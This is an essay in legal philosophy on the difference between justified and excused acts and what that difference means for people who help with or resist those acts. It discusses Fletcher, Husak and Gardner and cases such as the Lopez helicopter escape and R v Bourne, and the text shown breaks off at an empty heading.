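# Resisting and Assisting Harm Done in a Role: Justification, Excuse and AI Agents

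## What is the difference between a justified act and an excused one?

In criminal law, a defence is a ground for acquitting someone who has done what the definition of an offence describes. Lawyers and philosophers sort most defences into justifications and excuses. A defendant who pleads a justification claims that the act, though normally an offence, was not wrongful in the circumstances. A defendant who pleads an excuse concedes that the act was wrongful but denies being to blame for it. A court that accepts either plea acquits, so the distinction mainly affects other people who helped with the act or tried to stop it.

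Suppose a robber comes at a woman with a knife, and she breaks his arm with an iron bar that a passer-by has just handed her. In another street, a man in the grip of an insane delusion breaks a stranger's arm with an iron bar from a sane acquaintance who knew what he would do with it. Courts would acquit both the woman and the deluded man. Like the woman, the passer-by has done nothing wrong, but the acquaintance cannot use the deluded man's insanity as his own defence. Husak (1989), in *Justifications and the Criminal Liability of Accessories*, starts from a similar pair of cases and asks what explains the difference between the helpers. The American criminal-law scholar George Fletcher explains in his encyclopedia entry *Justification* that self-defence is generally available only against unlawful attacks. The robber therefore may not hit back and call it self-defence, but the stranger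 may fight off the deluded man.

Cases of this kind have four parties. The main actor does the act. The victim suffers it but need not be innocent. When the woman breaks the robber's arm, for example, the robber is the victim of her act. The helper assists or encourages the main actor. Lawyers call a helper who shares responsibility for an offence an accessory, and they call that shared responsibility complicity. The resister, who may be the victim or somebody else, tries to prevent or stop the act.

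### Justification, excuse and no offence at all

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57), drew the distinction from how people ordinarily respond when accused of doing something bad. Someone who offers a justification admits the act but argues that it was good, sensible or permissible, at least on that occasion. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was not good but argues that it is unfair to say only "he did it", because, for example, someone nudged him or his hand slipped. Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. Saying that I dropped it because an emotional storm was about to break out in the room is a justification, while saying that I dropped it because there was a wasp is an excuse. Austin acknowledged that some pleas are ambiguous. A man who says that his victim provoked him may mean that he lost control of himself or that he was entitled to retaliate.

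Fletcher did more than anyone to bring the distinction back into English-speaking criminal law. He places it in a series of three questions, asked in order. Did the act violate a prohibition of the criminal law? If so, was the violation unlawful, or did something justify it? If it was unlawful, is this particular person accountable for it? An answer in the accused's favour at any stage ends the inquiry.

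An act needs a justification only if it violates a prohibition, so some people who seem to need a defence do not. Nobody has to justify killing a fly, but someone who kills an aggressor must show why it was right despite the prohibition on killing people. Fletcher distinguishes the two kinds of case by whether we feel regret. After a justified killing we still sense that something bad has happened, whereas most people feel no such regret about surgery the patient agreed to. On his view, the patient's consent removes the harm, so there is nothing to justify.

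Fletcher and Paul Robinson, the leading American champions of the distinction, disagree about whether facts unknown to a person can justify his act. In one example, a patient punches his doctor out of anger over the bill, unaware that the doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. Fletcher holds that the patient is not justified, since a justification is a good reason for acting and the patient did not have that reason. Robinson thinks that the facts are enough and the actor's state of mind is irrelevant, as Christopher (1994) explains in *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*. Theorists are even more sharply divided over the reverse case, in which a person reasonably but wrongly believes that he is under attack.

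"Excuse" has a wide and a narrow use. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, John Gardner imagines three answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" One person had to protect himself, another lost his temper after an afternoon of needling, and a third was on a new medicine and had no idea what he was doing. Gardner counts only the lost temper as an excuse, because that person still claims to have reacted as a reasonable human being might. The medicated man denies that he was responsible for his actions at all, and Gardner puts insanity and infancy in the same class. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, calls such denials exemptions. The narrow use reflects a concern for self-respect, since few people want to win by pleading that they were out of their minds. The wide use, which covers both the lost temper and the medicine, is more useful for questions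 about helping and resisting. Neither of those two men claims that hitting was the right thing to do, and what others may do is supposed to depend on that.

English law once penalized excused killings but not justified ones. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, recalls that the public hangman committed justifiable homicide, while someone who killed by misadventure had only an excuse and forfeited his goods. After forfeiture ended in 1828, both pleas led to a plain acquittal, and the courts came to use "justification" and "excuse" as synonyms.

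Whether a court looks for a justification or an excuse can affect whether a defence succeeds. In *Howe and Bannister* (1987) the House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that duress is never a defence to murder. Critics replied that the judges had looked for a justification, which they were never going to find for killing an innocent person. They said the judges should have asked whether someone who kills under a dreadful threat always deserves to be condemned as a murderer. Smith agrees that this is the right question for a criminal court.

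Some defences are hard to classify as justifications or excuses. In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), a ship carrying cannabis from Colombia to a drop point off Alaska ran into engine trouble and bad weather, took shelter on the Canadian coast and struck a rock. The crew unloaded the cargo because the captain feared that the ship would capsize, and prosecutors charged them with importing it. The Supreme Court of Canada classed their defence, necessity, as an excuse, which means that the act stays wrongful even when the defence succeeds. But the judge who wrote for the majority also said that a driver who speeds to get an accident victim to hospital acts rightfully. Smith could not reconcile the two statements, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Although the distinction is usable in clear cases, Marcia Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses clear people in different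 ways and that it has been hard to agree on what the difference is.

### The received rule

Writers who take the distinction seriously usually think it affects what other people may do. The received rule is that others may assist a justified act but not resist it, and may resist an excused act but not assist it.

| | May others assist? | May others resist? |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified act** | Yes | No |
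| **Excused act** | No: helping is complicity | Yes |

Smith reports the rule with some detachment but thinks it fits English law well at the extremes. A gaoler who locks up a convicted prisoner acts on a court's order, and the prisoner commits an offence if he fights back. A nine-year-old who runs at someone with a knife commits no crime, because he is below the English age of criminal responsibility, but his target must surely be entitled to use whatever force is necessary to stay alive. Smith adds that there is surprisingly little authority for that last point.

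As Husak reconstructs the reasoning behind the rule, helping with a justified act cannot be wrong because the act is objectively right, and helping with an excused act cannot be right because the act is objectively wrong. The excuse does not cover the helper because it rests on a fact about the main actor, such as his delusion, that the helper does not share. Kent Greenawalt, a critic of sharp lines in this area, adds in a summary quoted by Christopher that if an act is justified, other people could properly do it themselves.

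### Liberties and claim-rights

The word "may" in the table covers two different legal positions. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld introduced the standard way to separate them in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913).

A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. Hohfeld called this a "privilege". One of his examples is a man who has never contracted to do a piece of work for another, and so has the privilege of not doing it, which is just the absence of a duty to do it. A claim-right, by contrast, consists in a duty that somebody else owes. In Hohfeld's scheme each position has a correlative, which is the position the other party must then occupy. A claim-right's correlative is that duty, but a liberty's is only a "no-right", meaning that the other party has no right that the act not happen.

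If two passengers see an unreserved train seat at the same moment, each is at liberty to take it. Neither has to leave it for the other, so whoever gets there first wrongs nobody by sitting down. A passenger who has booked a seat has more than a liberty, because the others must keep out of it.

If the justification of the woman with the iron bar gives her only a liberty, she does the robber no wrong by breaking his arm, but it doesn't follow that he must let her do it. He has a duty not to resist only if she also has a claim-right against interference. Schopp (1993) explains in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions* that Fletcher holds she does, because in his theory a justified actor has a right to act and everyone else therefore has a duty not to interfere.

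Neither the woman's liberty nor any claim-right she has gives the passer-by a liberty to help. His permission has to rest on the idea that there is no wrong for him to share in, or on the stronger idea that whatever justifies her would justify anyone.

The deluded man has neither a liberty nor a claim-right to attack the stranger. He still has a duty not to attack, and the court merely declines to blame him for breaching it. The stranger keeps a claim-right not to be hit, and anyone who resists the attack is defending that right.

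### Permissible, or right?

Theorists use "justified" in at least two senses, and whether a justification confers a bare liberty or something stronger depends partly on which sense is meant. In the weaker sense, a justified act is permissible, meaning that no duty forbids it, all things considered. In the stronger sense, it is the right thing to do and deserves support.

Fletcher defends the stronger sense. He argues partly from etymology, citing the Latin *jus*, or right. His more important argument is that the purpose of law is to suppress violence. If two people are fighting, he argues, the law should settle whose side others should take, and it cannot do so if both are merely permitted to fight.

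Husak gives the argument from Latin little weight and calls the argument from purpose circular, since whether the concept can settle whose side to take is the very thing in dispute. His positive case for the weaker sense is that a defence only has to prevent a conviction. Someone whose conduct was permissible has broken no duty and must go free, whether or not anyone admires what he did. (Husak goes on to doubt that helpers may always join in conduct that is merely permissible, a doubt with particular force for permissions attached to roles.)

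Schopp adds an example that challenges the stronger sense. A police officer answering a report of gunfire finds a six-year-old who has shot his sister, apparently thinking it a game. The child laughs, points the gun at the officer and begins to squeeze the trigger. The officer may justifiably shoot. But most people would consider an officer heroic if he held his fire and risked death rather than harm the child, and holding fire could not be heroic if shooting were the morally best thing to do. Justified acts are also not always duties. A bystander who would be justified in tackling a purse-snatcher to stop him may step aside instead.

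An act can also be permissible but unjustified, such as going out for a late drink when one has better reason to sleep. It is unjustified in what Edwards calls the narrow sense, in which an act is justified only if there is a reason for it that the reasons against it do not defeat.

Schopp's case of the officer seems to me decisive against reading "justified" as "commendable", at least for self-defence. But if justified acts are only permissible, we need an argument for the received rule that others may help with them and must not hinder them, which would follow almost immediately if justified acts were right.

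### Acts done in a role

Anyone can claim self-defence, but some defences seem to be available only to people who hold a particular job. A stranger who locks a man in a cell commits false imprisonment, but a gaoler who does so under a court's order does not.

A role-based act is something a person does as the occupant of a role, often on the instructions of another person or an organisation (the instructing party). A role-based permission is a permission that a person has, because of their role, to do something normally wrong. A gaoler's power to detain is an example. Some powers that police officers use are not role-based. For example, section 3 of the English Criminal Law Act 1967, which Smith quotes, allows any "person" to use reasonable force in making a lawful arrest or assisting in one.

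In one example, a police officer wrestles a suspect to the pavement and handcuffs him. Fletcher treats necessary force in a valid arrest as a standard justification, and the suspect may not fight back. This justification has an unusual source. A woman being robbed may hurt the robber because of what he is doing to her, but Schopp notes that a lawful arrest ordinarily requires only reasonable grounds for believing that the suspect has committed a crime. The officer may therefore have authority to use force on someone who has done nothing wrong.

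Suppose a gunner shells a farmhouse because his commander has ordered it. He cannot see the house and does not know who is inside. Austin used killing in battle as a clear example of justification, but the order complicates this case because the gunner can appeal to the commander's judgement instead of his own.

In the last example, a lawyer's client lent money on harsh terms to a neighbour who did not understand the contract. The contract is valid, the neighbour has missed a payment, and the client wants the house. The lawyer sues and wins. She has committed no offence, so Fletcher's series of questions stops at the start and she needs no defence in a criminal court. She may still need a moral defence, because she has helped to take a family's home on a claim she thinks is unjust. The distinction between justification and excuse applies to moral defences too. Gardner remarks that people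 use both in personal relationships and political debate, just as they do in law.

In each example, the role could either justify the act or excuse it. It could justify the act because the institution makes it right, or at least permissible. Courts cannot work if suspects may decide whether to comply, an army cannot fight if each gunner reconsiders every order, and people with unpopular claims would have no access to law if lawyers took only the cases they approved of. On this account, the defence belongs to the office, so the next person to hold it may do the same.

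The role might instead only excuse the act. The gunner had seconds to act, had no way to check, and faced a court martial if he refused. The lawyer had been trained for years to see this as what lawyers do. Someone who offers this kind of defence concedes that shelling the farmhouse or taking the house was wrong. The excuse is personal, so a successor who had time to think and was free to refuse could not use it. A role may also provide no defence at all, since holding an office does not make everything done in it right or forgivable.

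People who act in roles tend to conflate justification and excuse. "I was only doing my job" can mean that the job needed doing, or that the person who did it should not be blamed. Under the received rule, the difference matters a great deal to whether other people may help or interfere. If the role justifies the lawsuit, the paralegal who drafts the papers has helped with something permissible, and the neighbour's friends must not obstruct it. If the role only excuses the lawyer, the paralegal has assisted a wrong and needs an excuse too.

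## When does helping someone who has a defence make the helper guilty?

Neither the passer-by who supplied the iron bar nor the deluded man's acquaintance hit anyone. If either is guilty of anything, it is because of what somebody else did with the bar. Criminal lawyers call this derivative liability, meaning that an accessory's guilt depends on an offence that the main actor commits.

Derivative liability explains the received rule about helping. An accessory's guilt derives from the main actor's wrong, so the accessory is guilty only if the main actor did something wrong. Because a justification removes that wrong but an excuse does not, someone who helps with an excused act is guilty unless they have their own defence.

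According to a textbook discussion, *Justification versus Excuse*, a court may convict a sane person of murder for lending a gun to an insane killer, even if it acquits the killer. There must have been an offence to help with, but the helper's guilt does not depend on the main actor's conviction. American courts, for example, will convict an accessory even when nobody has caught or identified the main actor, provided the prosecution proves that somebody committed the offence.

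### The helicopter escape

Samantha Lopez and Ronald McIntosh met as inmates of a federal prison at Pleasanton, California, where she was serving a fifty-year sentence. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, gives the fullest account of their escape in *United States v. Samantha D. Lopez Ronald J. McIntosh* (1989). On 28 October 1986 the prison let McIntosh travel unescorted to another prison, and he never arrived. On 5 November he chartered a helicopter under a false name and, according to the pilot, forced him at gunpoint to land and get out. McIntosh then flew to Pleasanton, landed on the prison's athletic field and left with Lopez in less than a minute. The authorities caught the couple ten days later while they were buying wedding rings.

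Prosecutors charged Lopez with escape, and McIntosh with air piracy, using a gun to commit a crime and aiding her escape. Neither denied that she had escaped or that he had helped. Lopez claimed that the warden had threatened her life after she told him she had evidence of misused prison funds, and that guards had then tormented her for months. She said one guard left her a soda can full of broken glass. All the officials she accused denied her claims.

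In *United States v. Lopez*, McIntosh asked before trial for an instruction that if the jury acquitted Lopez because she acted under "necessity/duress", it must also acquit him of aiding her. The government replied that he could be guilty even if her defence succeeded. The trial judge, Lynch (1987), thought the answer depended on whether her defence was a justification or an excuse. In his examples, a man who burns a cornfield to keep a forest fire from a town of 10,000 people has a lesser-evil justification, because he prevents a greater harm, so anyone may help him. An insane bank robber has an excuse, so a court may still convict his sane getaway driver.

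Lopez's defence was harder to classify because it fitted neither duress nor necessity as traditionally defined. Duress involves someone who orders a crime and backs the order with a threat, and nobody had ordered Lopez to escape. Necessity involves natural forces, such as fire, and the danger she described came from prison staff. Courts dealing with prison escapes had used the two words interchangeably. Lynch chose necessity, which he classed as a justification, because Lopez claimed that she had chosen correctly, since breaking the law was a lesser evil than being killed or seriously injured. She did not claim that fear had overwhelmed her and made her choose badly. The government agreed with the classification. If the jury accepted her defence, there was therefore no offence for McIntosh to have aided, so Lynch granted the instruction.

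Lynch applied the received rule in an unusually pure form, but his reasoning depends on classifying necessity as a justification, a classification that other courts have rejected. The Supreme Court of Canada had called necessity an excuse in *Perka* three years earlier. A judge who followed *Perka* and otherwise reasoned as Lynch did would have told the jury that Lopez's defence did not help McIntosh. Even the Ninth Circuit remarked in a footnote that necessity "excuses" an escape, although the judges do not seem to have been using the word to classify the defence.

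McIntosh also claimed necessity in his own right, in case the jury rejected Lopez's defence. Lynch accepted that a person may plead necessity for a crime committed to rescue somebody else, including a stranger. McIntosh had to genuinely and reasonably believe that Lopez faced immediate death or serious injury, and there had to be no reasonable, legal alternative. This defence could have succeeded even if hers failed. If Lopez had invented the threats and McIntosh had good grounds for believing her, she would have had no justification for escaping, but his reasonable belief might still have led to his acquittal.

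Lynch at first refused to let McIntosh plead necessity to the air piracy and gun charges, because McIntosh had not explained why he needed to hijack anything. McIntosh explained at trial that he could not rent a helicopter himself because he had no valid pilot's licence, and that tighter security around the prison made it impossible to cut the fence. Lynch asked the government to suggest a reasonable and legal alternative, and it could not, so he let the jury consider necessity on every charge. The jury convicted both defendants on all charges.

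On appeal, the Ninth Circuit found that Lynch had wrongly told the jury that McIntosh's own defence to the aiding charge failed unless Lopez made a genuine effort to surrender once she was safe. That condition applied to Lopez's defence, because a prisoner goes on committing escape for as long as she stays away. Helping her is a different offence, which lasts only as long as the help does. Judge Hug wrote that McIntosh could be responsible for his own actions but not for hers. The jury should have considered whether he went on helping her after she was safe and had failed to give herself up.

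All three judges agreed that there had been a mistake, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. Judges Sneed and Choy thought it harmless and upheld McIntosh's conviction for aiding escape, because no rational jury could have doubted that he kept helping. When police arrested him at the jeweller's, he had two guns and $1,800 in his briefcase, and in his car they found a third gun and a scanner tuned to police broadcasts. Judge Hug would have reversed the conviction because nobody had asked the jury whether McIntosh had kept helping.

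The appeal also exposes a gap in the derivative argument, because an act can be justified when it begins and lose its justification later. If Lopez was telling the truth, she was justified in climbing into the helicopter, but probably not in staying at large ten days later, when she was shopping for rings. Under the instruction that Lynch granted before the trial, McIntosh could benefit from Lopez's justification only if the jury acquitted her of the whole escape, so he would have lost that benefit because she later failed to surrender. It makes more sense to ask whether what the main actor was doing at the time of the help was justified. The Ninth Circuit reached that result for McIntosh's own defence, and the same limit should apply when a helper relies on the main actor's defence.

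### An unlawful act and separate guilt

Section 27 of the German criminal code reflects the same argument. A person who helps with an offence is liable only if the main actor intentionally committed an unlawful act, but the main actor need not be to blame for it. German lawyers call this principle limited accessoriness. In terms of Fletcher's three questions, the helper's liability depends on the answers to the first two but not on the third, which is whether the main actor is personally accountable.

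Section 29 deals with that last question separately for each person. As translated in the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility*, it makes each participant liable "according to the measure of his own guilt". A teaching text from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, a German criminal-law institute, explains that excuses and other grounds that remove or reduce guilt therefore apply only to the person who has them. A sane helper has no defence based on the main actor's insanity, and an insane helper keeps his own defence even if the main actor was sane.

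An older German theory held that the law punishes accessories, such as someone who talks another person into a crime, for drawing the main actor into guilt. A teaching sheet from the University of Tübingen (2024) calls the theory outdated, because an accessory can now be liable even if the main actor bears no guilt. The acquaintance who armed the deluded man did not corrupt him, so his wrong is better described as helping to break a stranger's arm.

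German law, however, treats the helper more leniently than the main actor. Under section 27(2), the court starts from the main actor's penalty and must reduce it. The man who knowingly lends a gun to a deluded killer is guilty of murder according to the American textbook, but a German court would convict him of aiding the killing and give him a lower sentence. Section 28 requires a reduction where the offence depends on a personal characteristic that the helper lacks. If only a public official can commit an offence, for example, an outsider who helps can be guilty but must receive a lighter sentence.

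### R v Bourne

English judges reached a similar result in 1952. Sydney Bourne had terrorised his wife into submitting to sexual acts with a dog. He was convicted of aiding and abetting her to commit the offence then called buggery. On appeal he argued that he and his wife had no common plan, and that she could not have been convicted because she had acted under duress.

The court dismissed the appeal. LawTeacher's case summary, *R v Bourne* (2019), explains that the offence required only the physical act, so the wife's intent and consent were irrelevant. Proof of duress would have excused her from punishment, but the offence would still have taken place, so her husband could be guilty of aiding it.

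The court's reasoning fits the accepted rule, and the result was surely right, but its description of what happened is grotesque. To convict the husband as an accessory, it had to treat his victim as the offender and him as her assistant. He had also created the excuse he then tried to use. He is guilty because of what he did to her, and it is hard to believe that his guilt depends on her having done anything wrong.

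In *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), a man named Leak persuaded Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan believed that she did, and his belief was a defence to rape. The English Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting. The court reasoned that the wife had been raped whatever Cogan believed, and that Leak had brought this about by using Cogan as an instrument. The idea of using a person as an instrument comes from a different doctrine, under which someone who acts through an innocent agent commits the offence himself. A German court would have to use a doctrine of that kind here, because section 27 of the German Criminal Code requires the main act to be intentional, and Cogan did not intend to have sex with a woman who refused.

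### Whose wrong is it?

Bourne's case raises the question of what an accessory is guilty of. One answer is that he takes on a share of the main actor's wrong, as a partner might take on a share of a firm's debts. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), John Gardner argues instead that we each answer for our own actions, which include contributing to what other people do. On this view, the helper's wrong is his own contribution, though explaining why it is wrong requires mentioning the main actor's wrong.

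Gardner distinguishes main actors from accessories by how they cause harm. An accessory makes a difference to the world by making a difference to what a main actor does. A father who goes away for a month and leaves his toddler locked in the house without food kills her. If he instead fails to stop someone from poisoning her, the poisoner is the killer and the father is at most complicit. Someone who hires a hitman causes the death and is gravely responsible for it, but calling him the killer would ignore the hitman's part. Gardner borrows the word "nonproxyable" from the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish for acts such as killing and torturing, which nobody can commit through another person who is committing them.

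So far this supports the received rule. If an accessory's wrong consists in contributing to someone else's wrong, a helper who contributes only to justified acts has done no wrong of that kind. But Gardner also holds that justifying a wrong does not cancel it. A person with a justification has shown that he had sufficient reason for what he did, but his act is still a wrong that needed a reason. The derivative argument depends on the opposite premise, that a justified act is not a wrong.

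This disagreement is partly about words, because Gardner uses "wrong" for acts that may turn out to be justified, which the usual definition of justification rules out. But it also affects whether the helper has to explain what he did. On the derivative argument, the passer-by with the iron bar has nothing to explain, because the woman did no wrong. On Gardner's view, he contributed to breaking a man's arm and owes a reason for it. He has an excellent reason, since the robber was coming at her with a knife, but he must have acted for that reason.

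Gardner defends that last condition with the case of an arms dealer who says that if he did not sell the weapons, somebody else would. Even if he is right, preventing other people's sales can justify his own only if he sells in order to prevent them, and a dealer who sells for profit does not. The same applies to someone who helps with another person's crime and argues that it would have happened anyway.

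Gardner then asks whether a helper can justify being complicit, or whether only unjustified helpers are complicit at all. He thinks that at least some questions of justification have to be settled before deciding whether the helper is complicit. In *Lopez* the two possibilities appeared as separate defences. McIntosh would have aided no offence under the instruction based on Lopez's justification, whereas his own necessity defence would have meant that he aided an offence but was justified in doing so.

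### What an accessory must do and know

Gardner notes that in English law, trying to assist or encourage a crime is not complicity in it unless the attempt actually assists or encourages the offender. If a burglar leaves a borrowed crowbar in his van and climbs through an open window, the lender has tried to help and failed. That may be wrong, but it is not complicity in the burglary unless the loan encouraged the burglar.

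The help need not be necessary, however. A burglar may use the crowbar even though he could have forced the door without it. Gardner thinks that accessories always make a difference, but here there would have been a burglary either way. He replies that the lender has added a burglary to which he contributed. The lender may also have prevented one to which he would not have contributed, but he cannot subtract that burglary from the one he added, for the same reason that the arms dealer cannot. I find this less convincing than another of Gardner's points, that help often does determine whether the wrong is done. That risk can support a general rule against helping wrongdoers, even if the help is sometimes superfluous.

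Failing to prevent a wrong usually does not make someone complicit in it, although Gardner thinks it could in principle. He thinks everyone has reason to care about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them. His main reason for keeping complicity narrow is that people are generally better placed to control their own conduct than to police their neighbours'.

According to University of Zurich teaching slides on Swiss law (2015), a helper is guilty only if the main actor intentionally committed, or at least attempted, an unlawful offence. The helper must also have furthered the offence, and must have intended both the offence and his own contribution to it. A shopkeeper who sells an iron bar to a polite customer furthers whatever the customer does with it, but lacks the required intent. The deluded man's acquaintance is in a different position because he knew what would happen. He can be guilty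 without knowing that the man was deluded, since the delusion would not protect him even if he knew about it.

The last two questions in the slides are whether the helper's own conduct was unlawful and whether the helper is to blame. A justification can therefore clear the helper of guilt whether it belongs to the main actor or to the helper. If it belongs to the main actor, there is no unlawful act to help with.

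Suppose that the passer-by never saw the knife. He took the robber for a harmless man having an argument, disliked the look of him, and handed the woman the bar hoping she would hurt him. She used it to save herself. On the derivative argument, he is not complicit, because there was no unlawful attack for him to share in. Husak raises the possibility that a helper should benefit from the main actor's defence only if he knows the facts behind it and acts because of them. Fletcher and Robinson disagreed about the same issue in the case of the patient who punches his doctor. Robinson's view, on which the facts are enough, would clear the passer-by. Fletcher's view would deny him a justification, but he needs one only if he has helped with something wrongful.

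The sensible conclusion is that he is not an accessory to an assault, because the woman committed none. He did, however, try to help with one. He resembles the man whose crowbar stayed in the van, except that here the help was effective but there was no crime. A legal system that punishes attempts to aid a crime could convict him of that without finding that the woman did anything wrong.

### The father, the friend and the ladder

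A helper may also have an excuse where the main actor has no defence. In *Lynch v Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland* (1975), a man who had driven a group of killers was charged with aiding and abetting murder and pleaded duress. His plea rested on threats made to him, so it would not have excused the killers. It would fail in England now because *Howe and Bannister* ruled out duress as a defence to murder, but a helper can still raise excuses of his own.

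In Husak's most difficult case, somebody threatens to bloody the nose of a man's child unless the man burgles a house. He cannot do it alone, so he explains his trouble to a friend, who offers a ladder to reach a second-storey window. Husak assumes that the father has the defence of duress. The friend acts out of sympathy, and nobody coerces him. Writers nearly always class duress as an excuse, so under the received rule the father's act is wrongful and the friend is guilty of aiding a burglary.

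Husak does not accept that this settles the matter. He argues that if the law acquits a parent because some sacrifices are too great to demand, it is treating the act as permissible, which makes the defence look more like a justification. But he doubts that a permission which comes from being somebody's father extends to everyone else, so he does not conclude that the friend may help. That depends on whether friendship, like parenthood, allows some favouritism, and on whether lending a ladder for a burglary goes beyond what it allows. Husak says a complete answer needs a theory of such relationships.

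*Lopez* suggests another approach, which is to ask whether the friend has a necessity defence of his own. In a footnote, Lynch observed that a person who pleads duress because of threats to somebody else must generally be a relative of the person threatened, whereas necessity also covers the rescue of strangers. Lynch's version of necessity would not help the friend in Husak's example, because a bloody nose is not death or serious injury and there is no sign that the police were out of reach. But if the man making the threat were going to cripple the child within the hour and nobody else could stop him, burglary would clearly be the lesser evil. The friend could then plead necessity himself, whatever the law calls the father's defence.

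In the remaining cases, the threat is grave enough to excuse a frightened father but not to make burglary the lesser evil. The received rule seems harsh but defensible here, because the friend was under none of the pressure that excuses the father, and the householder had done nothing to deserve a burglary. German law would reduce the friend's sentence because he played a smaller part, but he would still be guilty.

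## Who may be resisted: the excused attacker, the justified one, or both?

The householder in Husak's example may surely push the father's ladder away from the window. The threat to the father's child may excuse him, but it gives him no right to enter the house. Under the received rule, no excuse gives a person a right to act, so others may resist any excused act. The other half of the rule, that nobody may resist a justified act, is harder to defend, because justified acts sometimes harm innocent people.

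### Unlawful force

Lawmakers have built the rule into self-defence by specifying which attacks people may meet with force. In the United States, the leading text is the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty-five states, according to the self-defence entry in *Justification*. The Code allows a person to use force that he believes is immediately necessary to protect himself against "unlawful force".

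Section 3.11(1) of the Code defines unlawful force. Force is unlawful if its target has not consented to it and using it is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue), or would be one but for a defence "not amounting to a privilege to use the force". The Code's examples of such defences are duress, youth, diplomatic status, and lack of intent, negligence or mental capacity. Delaware and New Jersey have enacted almost the same words, as FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 11. Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 471* and Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024) show.

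Under this definition the deluded man's blows are unlawful force, because insanity is not a privilege to hit people. The woman's blows against the robber are not, because she has a privilege to defend herself. A lawful arrest is also privileged force, even if the officer has the wrong man. Diplomatic status is the oddest item on the list, since it neither justifies nor excuses anything. As Schopp points out, immunity protects a diplomat from punishment but does not make his conduct permissible. If a diplomat attacks a waiter with a knife, the waiter may defend himself even though the local courts cannot try the diplomat, because the right to resist under the Code depends on whether the attacker was entitled to use force.

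A person can lose that entitlement during a fight. If the woman keeps hitting the robber after he has dropped his knife and collapsed, she is no longer defending herself, and her blows become unlawful. But under American law, someone who starts a deadly attack, as the robber did, regains the right to use deadly force in self-defence only after withdrawing completely from the fight. Courts disagree about whether someone who starts a minor attack and meets a deadly response may defend himself at once or must retreat first.

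German law reaches the same basic position. Section 32 of the criminal code, as translated in CJAD's *Self-defence*, covers action necessary to avert "an imminent unlawful attack on oneself or another". An attack is unlawful if nothing justifies it, whether or not the attacker is to blame. Section 27 applies the same concept of unlawfulness to helpers, so the same test determines whom people may resist and whom they may not help. Section 33 adds that a defender who goes too far out of confusion, fear or terror is not criminally liable, which German lawyers treat as an excuse. If the woman went on hitting the robber out of terror, a German court would acquit her, but her extra blows would still be unlawful and he could try to ward them off.

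### Force against people who are not to blame

American law allows a defender to use only force that is necessary and proportionate to the harm that threatens him. In an example from *Justification*, a frail old woman attacks a martial arts master with a knife. Killing her would be proportionate, because a knife can kill, but unnecessary if he could safely take the knife from her. The Model Penal Code also rules out deadly force if the defender knows he can retreat in complete safety, with exceptions for people attacked at home or at work. Most American states do not require retreat.

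These limits protect many blameless attackers in practice, since an adult can usually disarm a six-year-old. But they protect guilty attackers too. Whether a defender owes extra restraint to someone who is not to blame is a separate question.

Funk (2023) explains that German self-defence law rests mainly on protecting the legal order, summed up in the saying that the right need not yield to the wrong. It has a reputation for harshness because it allows even deadly force in defence of a wide range of rights, including property. Yet German courts and commentators expect defenders to show restraint when the attacker is a child or insane. The defender should step aside or fetch help if he can, and should accept a minor injury rather than inflict a serious one. Section 32 covers only acts that self-defence makes *geboten*, or called for, and lawyers base the restriction on that word.

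The restriction fits the rationale better than it first appears to. A thief who knows what he is doing challenges the legal order, so anyone who resists him defends that order as well as the property. A small child with a stick poses no such challenge, and the defender can step out of the way without conceding anything. The only remaining reason to hurt the child is the defender's own safety, which is a good enough reason when his life is at stake but not when he risks a bruise.

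Moral philosophers discuss the same problem in terms of liability to defensive harm. A person is liable if his own conduct means that necessary and proportionate defensive force would not wrong him. Jeff McMahan, whose *Killing in War* (2009) is central to this debate, holds that most excused attackers are liable, but that their excuse affects how much force is proportionate. According to Rodin's *Justifying Harm* (2011), McMahan thinks a defender may have to use less force, or accept more risk, against a partly excused attacker than against a fully responsible one.

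Rodin divides excuses into two kinds. Duress, insanity, infancy and reasonable mistake reduce a person's responsibility for what he does, but often leave enough to make him liable. Physical compulsion removes his responsibility entirely. In an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a man thrown down a well will crush the person at the bottom unless that person vaporises him with a ray gun. Rodin and McMahan think the falling man is no more liable than an innocent bystander.

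Otsuka (2013) agrees in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, and contrasts the falling man with a foreign dignitary at a reception. As you reach out to shake her hand, an unseen prankster projects a convincing image of a pistol onto yours. She has faced threats before, reasonably concludes that you are about to shoot her, and draws a gun. She is not to blame, but she is of sound mind and in control of her actions. Otsuka therefore holds that you may kill her in self-defence, although you may not kill the falling man.

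Otsuka's argument about the falling man relies on a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A subway train is heading towards you, and the only refuge is a small alcove that already has someone in it. You could force your way in, but you would crush him to death, and Otsuka assumes that you may not do this. He then argues that crushing this man is morally no different from vaporising the falling one, since in each case getting rid of the man's body is what saves you.

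Jonathan Quong, as Otsuka reports him, sees a difference between crushing the man in the alcove and destroying the falling man. The man in the alcove has a claim to the space he occupies, and by crushing him you take it over for your own use, whereas destroying the falling man makes no use of his body or space. Quong compares the alcove to a spot in a public park where a woman has settled down for a picnic. Someone who wants a better view of the lake may not simply move her. Otsuka answers that the picnicker could not reasonably keep the park's only view to herself from sunrise to sunset. He adds that crushing a two-year-old would be at least as wrong, although a child that age may be too young to have acquired a claim to the alcove.

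Otsuka's replies damage Quong's explanation, but I am not convinced that the two cases are alike. The falling man's body will kill you, whereas the man in the alcove endangers nobody. The dispute matters less to the received rule than it might seem to, because an excuse is a defence for something a person did, and the falling man is not doing anything. He is more like a falling rock than an attacker, except that killing him kills a person. The rule that people may resist excused acts applies to the dignitary, the child and the deluded man, and it holds up well there, provided that the defender uses the restraint their innocence calls for.

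### The incompatibility thesis

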